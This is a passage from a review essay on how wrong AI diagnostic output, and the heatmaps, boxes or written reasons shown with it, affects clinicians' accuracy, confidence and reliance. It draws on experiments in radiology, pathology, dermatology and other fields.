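The researchers also measured "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification. They scored how much a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice or departed from it, as a percentage, divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. A physician who fully adopted the advice would score 10 after 10 seconds and 4 after 25 seconds, while one who fully rejected it after 10 seconds would score −10. Scores were about 1.3 higher with boxes than with comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers see this as a risk of over-reliance,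 because physicians agreed faster with advice shown with boxes even when it was wrong.

However, the score can't distinguish a physician who skips the check from one who checks quickly, and looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two whole radiographs. Accuracy with wrong advice was similar in the two groups, so much of the difference in their scores on that advice probably reflects speed. The times in the table are more informative. Physicians spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on right advice, so neither kind of explanation seems to have made them slow down when the advice was wrong.

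No group received advice without an explanation. Physicians resisted wrong advice better in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which used the same eight radiographs but gave advice without explanations. However, its scoring was more lenient, so the difference doesn't show that explanations lowered accuracy.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without annotations on the radiograph, analyzing data from 222 physicians and six radiographs. Annotations raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points wasn't significant. The internal and emergency physicians also rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale.

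All the advice in that experiment was right. The annotations may have helped physicians see the abnormality for themselves, or may only have made them more willing to agree. Either effect would raise accuracy when the advice is right, but greater willingness to agree would lower accuracy when the advice is wrong.

### Heatmaps that highlighted the bones

Clinicians should find an explanation easiest to reject when it points to a place where the disease can't be. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They trained some models to rely on irrelevant features. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan, its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

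Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest radiographs. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. Two patients came without AI, and accuracy on these was 73%. Six came with AI predictions, which about half of the clinicians saw with heatmaps. (The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.) The Hospitalist gives the changes from the unaided figure:

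| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Accuracy was higher with heatmaps than without them, by 1.5 points for the ordinary model and 2.2 points for the biased one. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to spot bad reasoning, the difference should have been much larger for the biased model. Without heatmaps, the biased predictions lowered accuracy mainly by reducing specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have, and heatmaps did little to prevent this.

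The unaided figure comes from different patients, so the 11.3-point fall may partly reflect harder cases. This doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because the researchers assigned clinicians to the two groups at random.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious flaws and stop relying on the predictions. But a clinician who sees bright colours over the spine may decide that the heatmap is crude and keep the diagnosis. To reject the diagnosis, the clinician has to know that the colours mark the parts of the image the model used, not where the disease is. Even then, pneumonia is a reasonable suspicion in an 80-year-old with respiratory failure, so the diagnosis could be right although the model used the wrong part of the image.

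### Written reasons

Text is easier to interpret than a coloured image, which may make clinicians less likely to reject wrong output when the AI explains it in writing. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not radiologists, each judged 80 chest radiographs. For every radiograph, an AI suggested one finding, and the participant decided whether it was present. Each participant saw 20 radiographs with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both, in an order that varied between participants. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Real software generated the explanations, and three radiologists rated how much correct information each one contained.

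When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written reasons than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Yet they liked written reasons best. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with written reasons, although all versions were equally accurate.

Text explanations misled participants most when the AI's suggestion was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate. In those cases, participants agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often with a text explanation than with none. An explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the image but attribute it to the wrong disease. A reader who sees that the description matches the image may then accept the diagnosis too.

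Inaccurate explanations sometimes helped clinicians recognize a wrong suggestion. When the explanation was good and the answer right, or both were poor, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points over the suggestion alone. When a good explanation came with a wrong answer, or a poor one with a right answer, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Overall, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Wrong suggestions usually had less accurate explanations, but the researchers chose cases to cover the whole range of quality, so the balance of help and harm could be different in a clinic. Several of the differences were also barely significant, and the researchers made many comparisons.

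The software wrote its reasons to fit the finding it had already predicted. In their skin experiments, Xu and colleagues similarly used a language model to explain another model's prediction. In one example, the prediction was melanoma, but the lesion was a benign mole. The explanation matched the mole's slightly abnormal appearance to the criteria for melanoma and included a claim that the mole's two halves differed in shape.

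Members of the public lost 21.1 points of accuracy when a wrong prediction came with text of this kind. They lost 17.0 points when it came with similar images, 15.3 with a heatmap and 14.6 with no explanation. Text also helped them most when the prediction was right, raising accuracy by 13.4 points compared with 8.6 without an explanation. The text therefore made people agree with the AI more but did not help them tell when it was wrong.

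Orson Xu, who led the research, told Zewe that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." The evidence that explanations help experts is thin. Primary care physicians gained less accuracy overall with written reasons than with predictions alone, though not significantly less. They had so little accuracy to lose that their results can't show which explanation best helps them recognize a wrong prediction. The clearest benefit of written reasons was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better.

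In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and CT or MRI images. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the rest saw output from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. The output came in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

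| | Brief answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the right leading diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +12.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

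Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, the only format significantly better than having no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but not compared with the brief answer. The percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 readings (30%) with step-by-step reasoning and 34 of 120 (28%) with the brief answer. Radiologists seem to have done better with step-by-step reasoning than with the brief answer because they accepted right diagnoses more often and received one more right diagnosis.

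Whenever the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning was also wrong, so radiologists always had a flaw in the reasoning to find. Yet they rejected wrong diagnoses no more often than radiologists who had seen almost no reasoning.

To allow for differences in the AI's accuracy, the researchers also compared the groups on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with brief answers. These percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, and they are so high that the AI was almost certainly right about all eight. The comparison therefore can't show which format best helps radiologists reject the same wrong diagnosis.

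The result for lists is surprising, because doctors write lists of possible diagnoses partly to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of other diagnoses. That can't be the whole explanation, since three of the seven lists with a wrong leading diagnosis included the right one further down. Case difficulty may also have contributed, because the AI got seven cases wrong in the list format and only four in the step-by-step format, and radiologists may have found the additional ones harder.

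### Why heatmaps seemed to work in Milan

The Milan mammography study is an exception to these results, because its radiologists followed altered BI-RADS categories about half as often when they also saw a heatmap. Much of that drop probably came from practice, since the heatmaps came last, as the boxes did in the Rhode Island study. Jabbour and colleagues assigned heatmaps at random and found that they gave almost no protection. Prinster and colleagues found that boxes gave no more protection than typical images, and Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave no more than a brief answer. None of these three experiments repeated the same cases with explanations added last.

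The Milan heatmaps may also have made errors unusually easy to spot, because they could contradict the altered categories beside them. Kayser and colleagues' experiment was closer to how a real product fails, because the software produced explanations for its own wrong suggestions, and these could make a mistake look well supported.

An obvious contradiction doesn't always lead clinicians to reject wrong output, as the highlighted bones showed. The readers' backgrounds may explain part of the difference. The six in Milan were breast radiologists who judge such lesions every day, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' participants were general hospital clinicians, who may not have known how to interpret a heatmap.

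The size of the error could matter too, because the explanation may point to the right place when the error is small. If a category is one step off, the heatmap can still direct the radiologist to the real lesion, which the radiologist can then grade independently. But if the advice reports a nodule and the patient has a broken rib, a box around the supposed nodule draws attention away from the rib. Large errors probably aren't easier to reject. Yu and colleagues found that larger errors in the AI's probabilities pulled radiologists further from the truth, and clinicians in the Michigan trial accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

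No experiment has varied both the size of the error and the kind of explanation. A better test of the Milan result would use the software's own mistakes and the heatmaps it produced for them, and would randomise whether radiologists see the heatmaps in the first or last session.

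## Experience, confidence and time pressure

Inexperienced readers usually make the most mistakes when the AI is wrong. They may defer to it more readily, or they may know less, so they can't tell that the output is wrong and would have misread many of the same cases alone. Encouraging trainees to trust their own judgement could help if they are abandoning sound opinions, but it would do little if they lack the knowledge to form them.

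### Yielding more readily or knowing less

Suppose an expert working alone reads 80% of a set of cases correctly and a novice reads 40% correctly, and that wrong AI output makes each of them give up half of their correct answers. The expert ends up with 40% and the novice with 20%. The novice looks easier to mislead because their final accuracy is half the expert's, but both gave up the same share of their correct answers, and the expert lost twice as many. Determining whether novices are easier to mislead or were just less accurate to begin with therefore requires unaided readings, which the Cologne mammogram experiment lacked.

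In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 medical students and primary care physicians in Sweden classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as normal, acute infection, or fluid without acute infection. Immediately afterwards they saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from a sham AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs. The table shows the results for those three.

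| Clinical experience | Readers | Correct unaided | Correct aided | Loss | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 18 points | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 15 points | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 20 points | about 47% |

(The last column is calculated from the published ratios of correct answers given up to correct answers kept.)

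The most experienced physicians were 19 percentage points more accurate than the students when both groups saw the wrong AI output. They were 21 points more accurate without it, so nearly all of the gap came from what they already knew. The students gave up a larger share of their correct answers after seeing the output, but if they had done so at the physicians' rate, their accuracy with the output would have been only about 4 points higher.

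Even those 4 points may reflect the students' lack of knowledge. The students were right 35% of the time, about as often as someone guessing among three diagnoses. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which they had no reason to stick with. The students also weren't more likely to follow the AI in general. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct diagnosis about 48% of the time, compared with about 60% for the most experienced physicians. Experience seems to have made readers better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more resistant to all advice.

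Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. They base this on the ratio of correct answers given up to correct answers kept, which was 0.9 for this group and above 1 for the others. But a ratio of 0.9 means that these physicians gave up almost half of their correct answers, and their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. The result rests on only three photographs, so the exact size of the loss is a poor guide to the effect of other wrong outputs, and the small differences between the groups could easily be chance. These photographs were also harder than the rest, so participants might have changed some answers on a second look even without AI.

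### Residents given wrong risk estimates

The Ankara study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much larger difference between novices and more experienced readers. It tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast cases that ChatGPT had written and two breast radiologists had checked. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

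Each case came with an estimated risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Half of the residents saw a suitable estimate and half saw a wrong one, which differed from the suitable one by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and the next step for the patient, then rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5. A category counted as correct if it fell in the right group (1–2, 3 or 4–5).

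| | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents: correct next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: correct next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early residents: correct BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced residents: correct BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Early residents: median confidence in the estimate | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents: median confidence in the estimate | 5 | 1 |

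The same cases appeared with right and wrong estimates, so each difference in accuracy combines the gain from right estimates with the loss from wrong ones. For the advanced residents' choice of next step, the difference was only 1.3 points, so the loss was probably small, although the confidence interval extends to about 11 points. For the early residents, the difference was 32 points, but it is unknown how much of that was loss.

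In the malignant cases, the early residents seem to have relied on the estimate because they couldn't judge the findings themselves. When the estimate was right, they chose the correct next step 92% of the time but the correct BI-RADS group only 44% of the time. They apparently acted on the high risk figure without recognising how suspicious the findings were. When the estimate was wrong, only 48% of their decisions were correct. The confidence ratings fit this explanation, since advanced residents' ratings dropped from 5 to 1 when the estimate was wrong, while early residents' dropped only from 4 to 3.

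The residents read written reports, not images. Someone who reads that a mass has spiky edges only has to know what spiky edges mean, and doesn't have to find the mass or judge its outline. Advanced residents know this well, so the format favored them. They would probably have resisted wrong estimates less well on real mammograms, where the very experienced radiologists in Cologne graded fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The study also can't separate seniority from breast training, because every advanced resident had both.

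### When stronger readers lose more

Skilled readers can lose more accuracy than weaker ones because they get more cases right to begin with. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found a possible example when they reanalysed the British trial of CAD prompts in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. In that trial, 50 readers each read the same 60 cancers and 120 other cases with and without CAD, in random order. The trial had detected no significant average effect of CAD on the readers.

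The researchers scored each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for a reader who can't tell cancers from normal cases and 1 for a perfect reader. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then modelled how the chance of recalling a cancer depended on skill and difficulty, separately with and without CAD, and took the difference. This difference suggested dividing the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5.

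| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 37 | 4 |
| Sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers without CAD | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Sensitivity of the 6 strongest readers without CAD | 92.2% | 40.4% |

With CAD, the weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. CAD marked most of the easier cancers, so it could draw readers' attention to ones they had overlooked, but it left most of the harder cancers unmarked. Strong readers working alone found some of these, perhaps from faint signs, and the lack of a prompt may have led them to dismiss them. The weaker readers found fewer of the harder cancers even without CAD, so there were fewer that a missing prompt could lead them to dismiss.

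This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 14.5-point fall amounts to about 13 correct recalls among six readers, whom the researchers chose after seeing the results. When they divided the cancers by whether CAD had marked them, they found no significant effect on either group, although the explanation predicts a loss on the unmarked ones.

Some of the fall would have happened without CAD. The six were classed as the strongest readers because they did well in the unaided session, and some of that success was probably luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much effect. Losing that luck would pull the six readers' sensitivity back towards the average for all 50 readers, about 31% on the harder cancers, but not below it. Their sensitivity with CAD was about 26%, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though with so few readings the gap between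 26% and 31% could be chance.

### Where experience protected readers

Experience gave some protection in several imaging experiments. In Cologne and Milan, more experienced radiologists followed wrong BI-RADS categories less often. Very experienced readers cleared scans with false aneurysm marks as often as they had cleared the same scans without AI. But in Gaube and colleagues' study of chest radiographs, years in practice did not predict which physicians would follow wrong advice, and in Tschandl and colleagues' study of skin diagnosis, falsified AI output could make even experts less accurate. The very experienced Nottingham readers still missed far more of the cancers that the AI had not marked than they did when reading without it.

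Much of this pattern makes sense if experience mainly helps clinicians check the AI's output, because a false mark is easier to check than a missing one. When the AI gives a confident diagnosis of an ambiguous lesion, clinicians may also find nothing decisive to check it against.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts with more than 15 years' experience moved about 0.18 less towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five years. That figure comes from a statistical model, and only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience. Moving less reduces the harm from a wrong estimate but also the benefit of a right one. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which compared AI explanations, found the opposite trend among ten clinicians who predicted whether patients would need hospital care. Those with more years of experience agreed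 with the AI more.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior physicians have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from an incorrect one. The eardrum experiment doesn't support this. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 14 points for the students and 16 for the most experienced physicians, and when it was wrong, both groups lost similar amounts of accuracy. At those rates, the AI would no longer improve either group's overall accuracy once it was wrong in about 44% of cases.

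### Readers who are unsure and readers who become too sure

Readers are more likely to change an answer when they were unsure of it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* followed ten residents in Craiova, Romania, who had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. They assigned BI-RADS categories to 223 breasts without AI and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the AI output alongside their earlier answers and could revise the category or the confidence rating. They changed the category in 27.0% of the readings they had rated 2 for confidence and 3.6% of those they had rated 5.

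The residents chose a reason for each change from three options.

| Reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in AI over initial judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

When residents changed only their confidence, they rarely cited anything new in the image. They seem to have been reassured without rechecking it, but the answer options may exaggerate this pattern. Residents who felt surer because the AI agreed with them had no option for that reason, and "trust in AI" was probably the closest.

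The residents' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' answer and 80 moved further away. The study didn't separate right from wrong AI output. It also had no group that reread the images without AI, so the changes may be partly due to rereading alone.

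Wrong output can also lower accuracy without lowering confidence. On the three eardrum photographs with wrong AI output, readers' accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but their mean confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch with written records. The software in the study underlines behaviours in a child's notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child has autism. Each of 21 clinicians and trainees judged two children with the software and two without it. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.31 when the software was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

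When the software was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while clinicians who had completed training got four of six right. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction with training, but ten decisions about two children are far too few to establish one. If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still come from the trained clinicians by chance about 7% of the time.

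The researchers also accidentally left a sentence in one of the two children's records stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and only two of the six people who saw that suggestion reached the right decision. Three of six did so without the software, so several people probably overlooked or discounted the sentence regardless of the AI.

The link between confidence and reliance on AI may depend on when confidence is measured. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident when working alone moved slightly less towards the AI's answer, while those who were more confident with that answer in view had moved more. The researchers suggest that confidence gained from the AI may increase reliance on it. It is at least as likely that reliance increases confidence, since people often feel surer after moving their answer closer to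 someone else's. A high confidence rating given after seeing the AI's answer is therefore weak evidence that the reader has checked the image.

### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues also used their pathology experiment to test time pressure. The 28 experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in each image patch, with a ten-second countdown for half of the patches. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that proportion of tumour cells. The experts corrected 29 wrong judgements after seeing correct AI output, but abandoned 38 correct ones after seeing wrong output. On average, the AI still brought their estimates closer to the true values.

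| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in the overturned estimates | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average movement towards the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

About 7% of judgements were overturned with or without the countdown, but the experts may still have been less resistant under time pressure. If the countdown lowered their unaided accuracy, there were fewer correct judgements to overturn, and the 19 overturned would be a larger share of them. In *The PERFORM Study*, time limits cut residents' unaided accuracy on obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios from 73.2% to 49.6%. The effect in the pathology experiment was much smaller, and the average unaided error rose only from 13.6 to 15.3 points.

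The overturned estimates were 8.4 points further from the truth under time pressure, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers compared two groups of 19 estimates without a significance test, and a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points closer to the truth under time pressure to 21 points further away. Experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure. That increase was statistically significant, but it explains little of the difference. If an expert's own estimate were 20% and the AI's were 60%, moving 0.54 of the way to the AI's estimate rather than 0.48 would raise the final estimate by only about 2 points.

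A larger error doesn't always do more harm. For a sample with 20% tumour cells, estimates of 30% and 50% would both lead the laboratory to treat it as suitable for sequencing. The size of the error would matter more if the doctor used the percentage itself to interpret the test.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two other experiments on time pressure, one in which people relied more on automation when time was short and one in which they relied on it less. A hurried reader may accept the AI's answer to save effort, or may ignore it because considering it takes time. Which happens could depend on the display's design, since a reader can take in a single word much faster than a list of probabilities.

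Time pressure can also make checking less useful. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* asked people to answer clinical questions alone and then with a tool for searching medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but only 10.3 points under high pressure. The tool was not an AI that suggested diagnoses, so the study did not directly test the effect of wrong output. But a clinician who doubts an AI result may need the same kind of search to check it.

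A countdown doesn't reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic well, because that pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. Long sessions also cause fatigue, which can impair reading even without AI. Krupinski and colleagues, whom Hedman and colleagues cite, found in 2010 that radiologists detected abnormalities less accurately after long workdays. That finding doesn't establish that wrong AI output reduces tired readers' accuracy more. Tired readers may defer to it more, but they would also give fewer correct answers without it, so the conditional accuracy loss could rise or fall. To find out, researchers would have to test the same readers early and late in a shift, with and without wrong output, on cases of equal difficulty.

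## Whether knowing that AI errs protects clinicians

A hospital can't quickly give its readers more experience or shorter worklists, but it can warn them that the AI makes mistakes. Most of them know that already. How much the knowledge helps depends on how specific it is. Suppose an ECG program reports atrial fibrillation or flutter. The clinician might know any of the following:

- Computer interpretations are sometimes wrong.
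- This program is wrong in about 9% of such reports, as in the Swedish health centres.
- Its mistakes tend to occur when the patient has early extra beats or is moving a limb.
- The signal on this particular tracing is noisy, so the report may be wrong.

Out of 100 such reports, 91 are right and nine are wrong. A clinician who knows only that computers err has no more reason to doubt the nine than the 91. Knowing the error rate helps the clinician judge how much to doubt the reports on average, but not which ones to doubt. Suppose extra beats cause five of the nine errors and also appear on ten correctly labelled tracings. A clinician who knows about this weakness can pick out those 15 reports, a third of which are wrong, and check them carefully. Fewer than 5% of the other 85 are wrong. If the software tends to issue a warning when it is wrong, a warning on the individual tracing helps in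 the same way, without relying on the clinician's memory.

A general warning may simply make readers follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong. In the hypothetical reader study used earlier, the AI raised accuracy by 7 points where it was right and lowered it by 25 where it was wrong, for a net gain of 2.2 points. If a warning weakened the AI's influence by a third on every case, the loss would fall to about 17 points, the gain to less than 5, and the net gain to about 1.5. The AI would mislead readers less often, but they would make more mistakes overall than without the warning. Following the AI less on every case improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong so often that it does more harm than good.

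A general warning could still help indirectly, by making readers look harder at every image. Warned readers might also keep the answers they feel sure of and take the AI's advice only when unsure. This works only if their confidence reflects their accuracy, and the two correlated only weakly among the fellows who read ECGs in Brno.

Asking clinicians how much they trust the AI won't show whether knowing that it errs protects them. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly through self-reports. But Gaube and colleagues' radiologists followed AI advice as often as a colleague's even though they rated it lower. The radiologists in Rhode Island also followed the AI's mistakes, even though the researchers had told them approximately how accurate it was.

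### Telling people to ignore the marks

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments that tested warnings, each with 40 participants, none of them clinicians. As in Kunar and colleagues' 2017 experiments, participants searched for masses pasted into normal mammograms, with red boxes as CAD prompts. When an image contained a mass, the box surrounded it in 60% of cases, was in the wrong place in 20% and was missing in 20%. A quarter of the images without a mass had a false box.

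In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of CAD and half read one about its drawbacks. The messages in the first experiment were mild. One group read that the prompts greatly helped people find cancers, and the other read that using the prompts incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. The messages in the later experiments were much stronger. The researchers told one group that the prompts had accurately predicted where the cancer was and asked them to use the prompts. They told the other group that the prompts were often incorrect and ordered them to ignore the prompts.

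The table shows how the groups that read about the costs compared with those that read about the benefits.

| | Mild warning, mass in 50% of images | Order to ignore, cancer in 50% | Order to ignore, cancer in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, box in the wrong place | No clear difference | Fewer (p = 0.04) | No clear difference |
| Misses, no box | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
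| Misses, correct box | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| False alarms, false box | No clear difference | Fewer (p = 0.03) | Fewer (p = 0.005) |

The mild warning therefore had no measurable effect. The order to ignore the prompts reduced both kinds of error in the second experiment, by about 0.7 standard deviations each. Each reduction is weak evidence on its own, because Kunar and Watson's Bayesian analysis found it only about twice as likely if the messages made a difference as if they didn't. The evidence is much stronger for a score that combines misses and false alarms to measure how well participants told cancers from normal tissue. When the box was wrong, the data on that score favoured a real difference by about 36 to 1 in the second experiment and 6 to 1 in the third.

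The cause of the difference is less clear. The order to ignore the prompts may have protected people, or the request to use them may have made people rely on them more than they otherwise would. Every participant read one of the two messages, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

Ordering people to ignore the prompts also goes well beyond telling them that CAD can be wrong, and a hospital that wanted its radiologists to ignore the prompts could switch them off. Participants who received this order still found as many of the correctly boxed cancers as the others. This may be because a bright red box draws the eye whether or not a person intends to use it, and these participants could then recognise the mass for themselves. A radiologist who ignored a suggested BI-RADS category wouldn't get this help, because a category doesn't lead the eye to anything.

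Participants missed about as many of the cancers that had no box, regardless of which message they had read. Experienced readers in Nottingham also often missed unmarked cancers when they used AI. People who are warned about incorrect boxes may not consider that a missing box can also be an error. Being told to ignore the prompts doesn't seem to have made participants search longer, either. In the second experiment, those told to ignore the prompts averaged 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 seconds for those asked to use them.

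When only 10% of images contained a cancer, reading about the drawbacks of CAD still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Part of the drop in false alarms came from general caution, since participants who read about the drawbacks were less willing to report a cancer at all. Cancer is far rarer than 10% in a screening clinic. Kunar and Watson write that a few simple instructions can "dramatically improve" reading with CAD, which is too strong because the instructions did not reduce missed cancers under the most realistic conditions tested. They suggest that trainee radiologists might benefit most, but they didn't test any.

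### Videos for and against AI

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists, about a third from Europe and the rest from Iran. Each graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. A sham AI suggested a BI-RADS category for each breast, and 8 of its 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two. In an experiment on attitudes, one group first watched a video in which experts described the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its pitfalls, a third saw both sides, and a fourth saw no video. The remaining radiologists were in a parallel experiment on explanations, in which neither heatmaps nor charts of the image's features made a significant difference.

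Across the whole study, radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, almost the same gap as in Cologne. The four video groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

This is weak evidence that attitudes don't matter. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, so each group had about 13 people and made roughly 105 gradings with a wrong suggestion. A gap of 12 percentage points between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

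The measure may also be flawed. When the researchers compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, they used the average error on the BI-RADS scale, which was 0.06 and 0.05 of a category. Radiologists graded 36% of breasts incorrectly, so averages that small are possible only if grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. The wrong suggestions were evenly balanced between too high and too low, so a group that followed all of them could have the same average error as a group that followed none. If the researchers compared the video groups in the same way, they could have missed even a large protective effect.

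Attitudes may affect how readers treat correct suggestions. Radiologists sometimes saw a correct category from the AI and chose a lower one. Only 4% of these decisions came from radiologists who had watched the favourable video, although they would have made up about 14% of participants if the groups were equal in size. The researchers found this while exploring many such patterns, so it may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if a general message raised or lowered trust in all the AI's output.

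Radiologists who graded correctly despite a wrong AI suggestion averaged 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds overall. They may have been right because they checked more carefully, or disagreeing with the AI may have slowed them down.

Distrust can also be hard to separate from skill. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI output lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who trusted AI less. The radiographers may have kept their first answers because they were sceptical of AI, or because they knew more about radiographs. If scepticism was the reason, it could also have made them keep first answers that the AI correctly contradicted.

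### Physicians with twenty hours of training

A course can teach much more than a warning or a video. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions without images. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

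The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), answers earned reasoning points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed them, the leading diagnosis and the next steps.

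| | Unmodified advice | Errors for three of six patients | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

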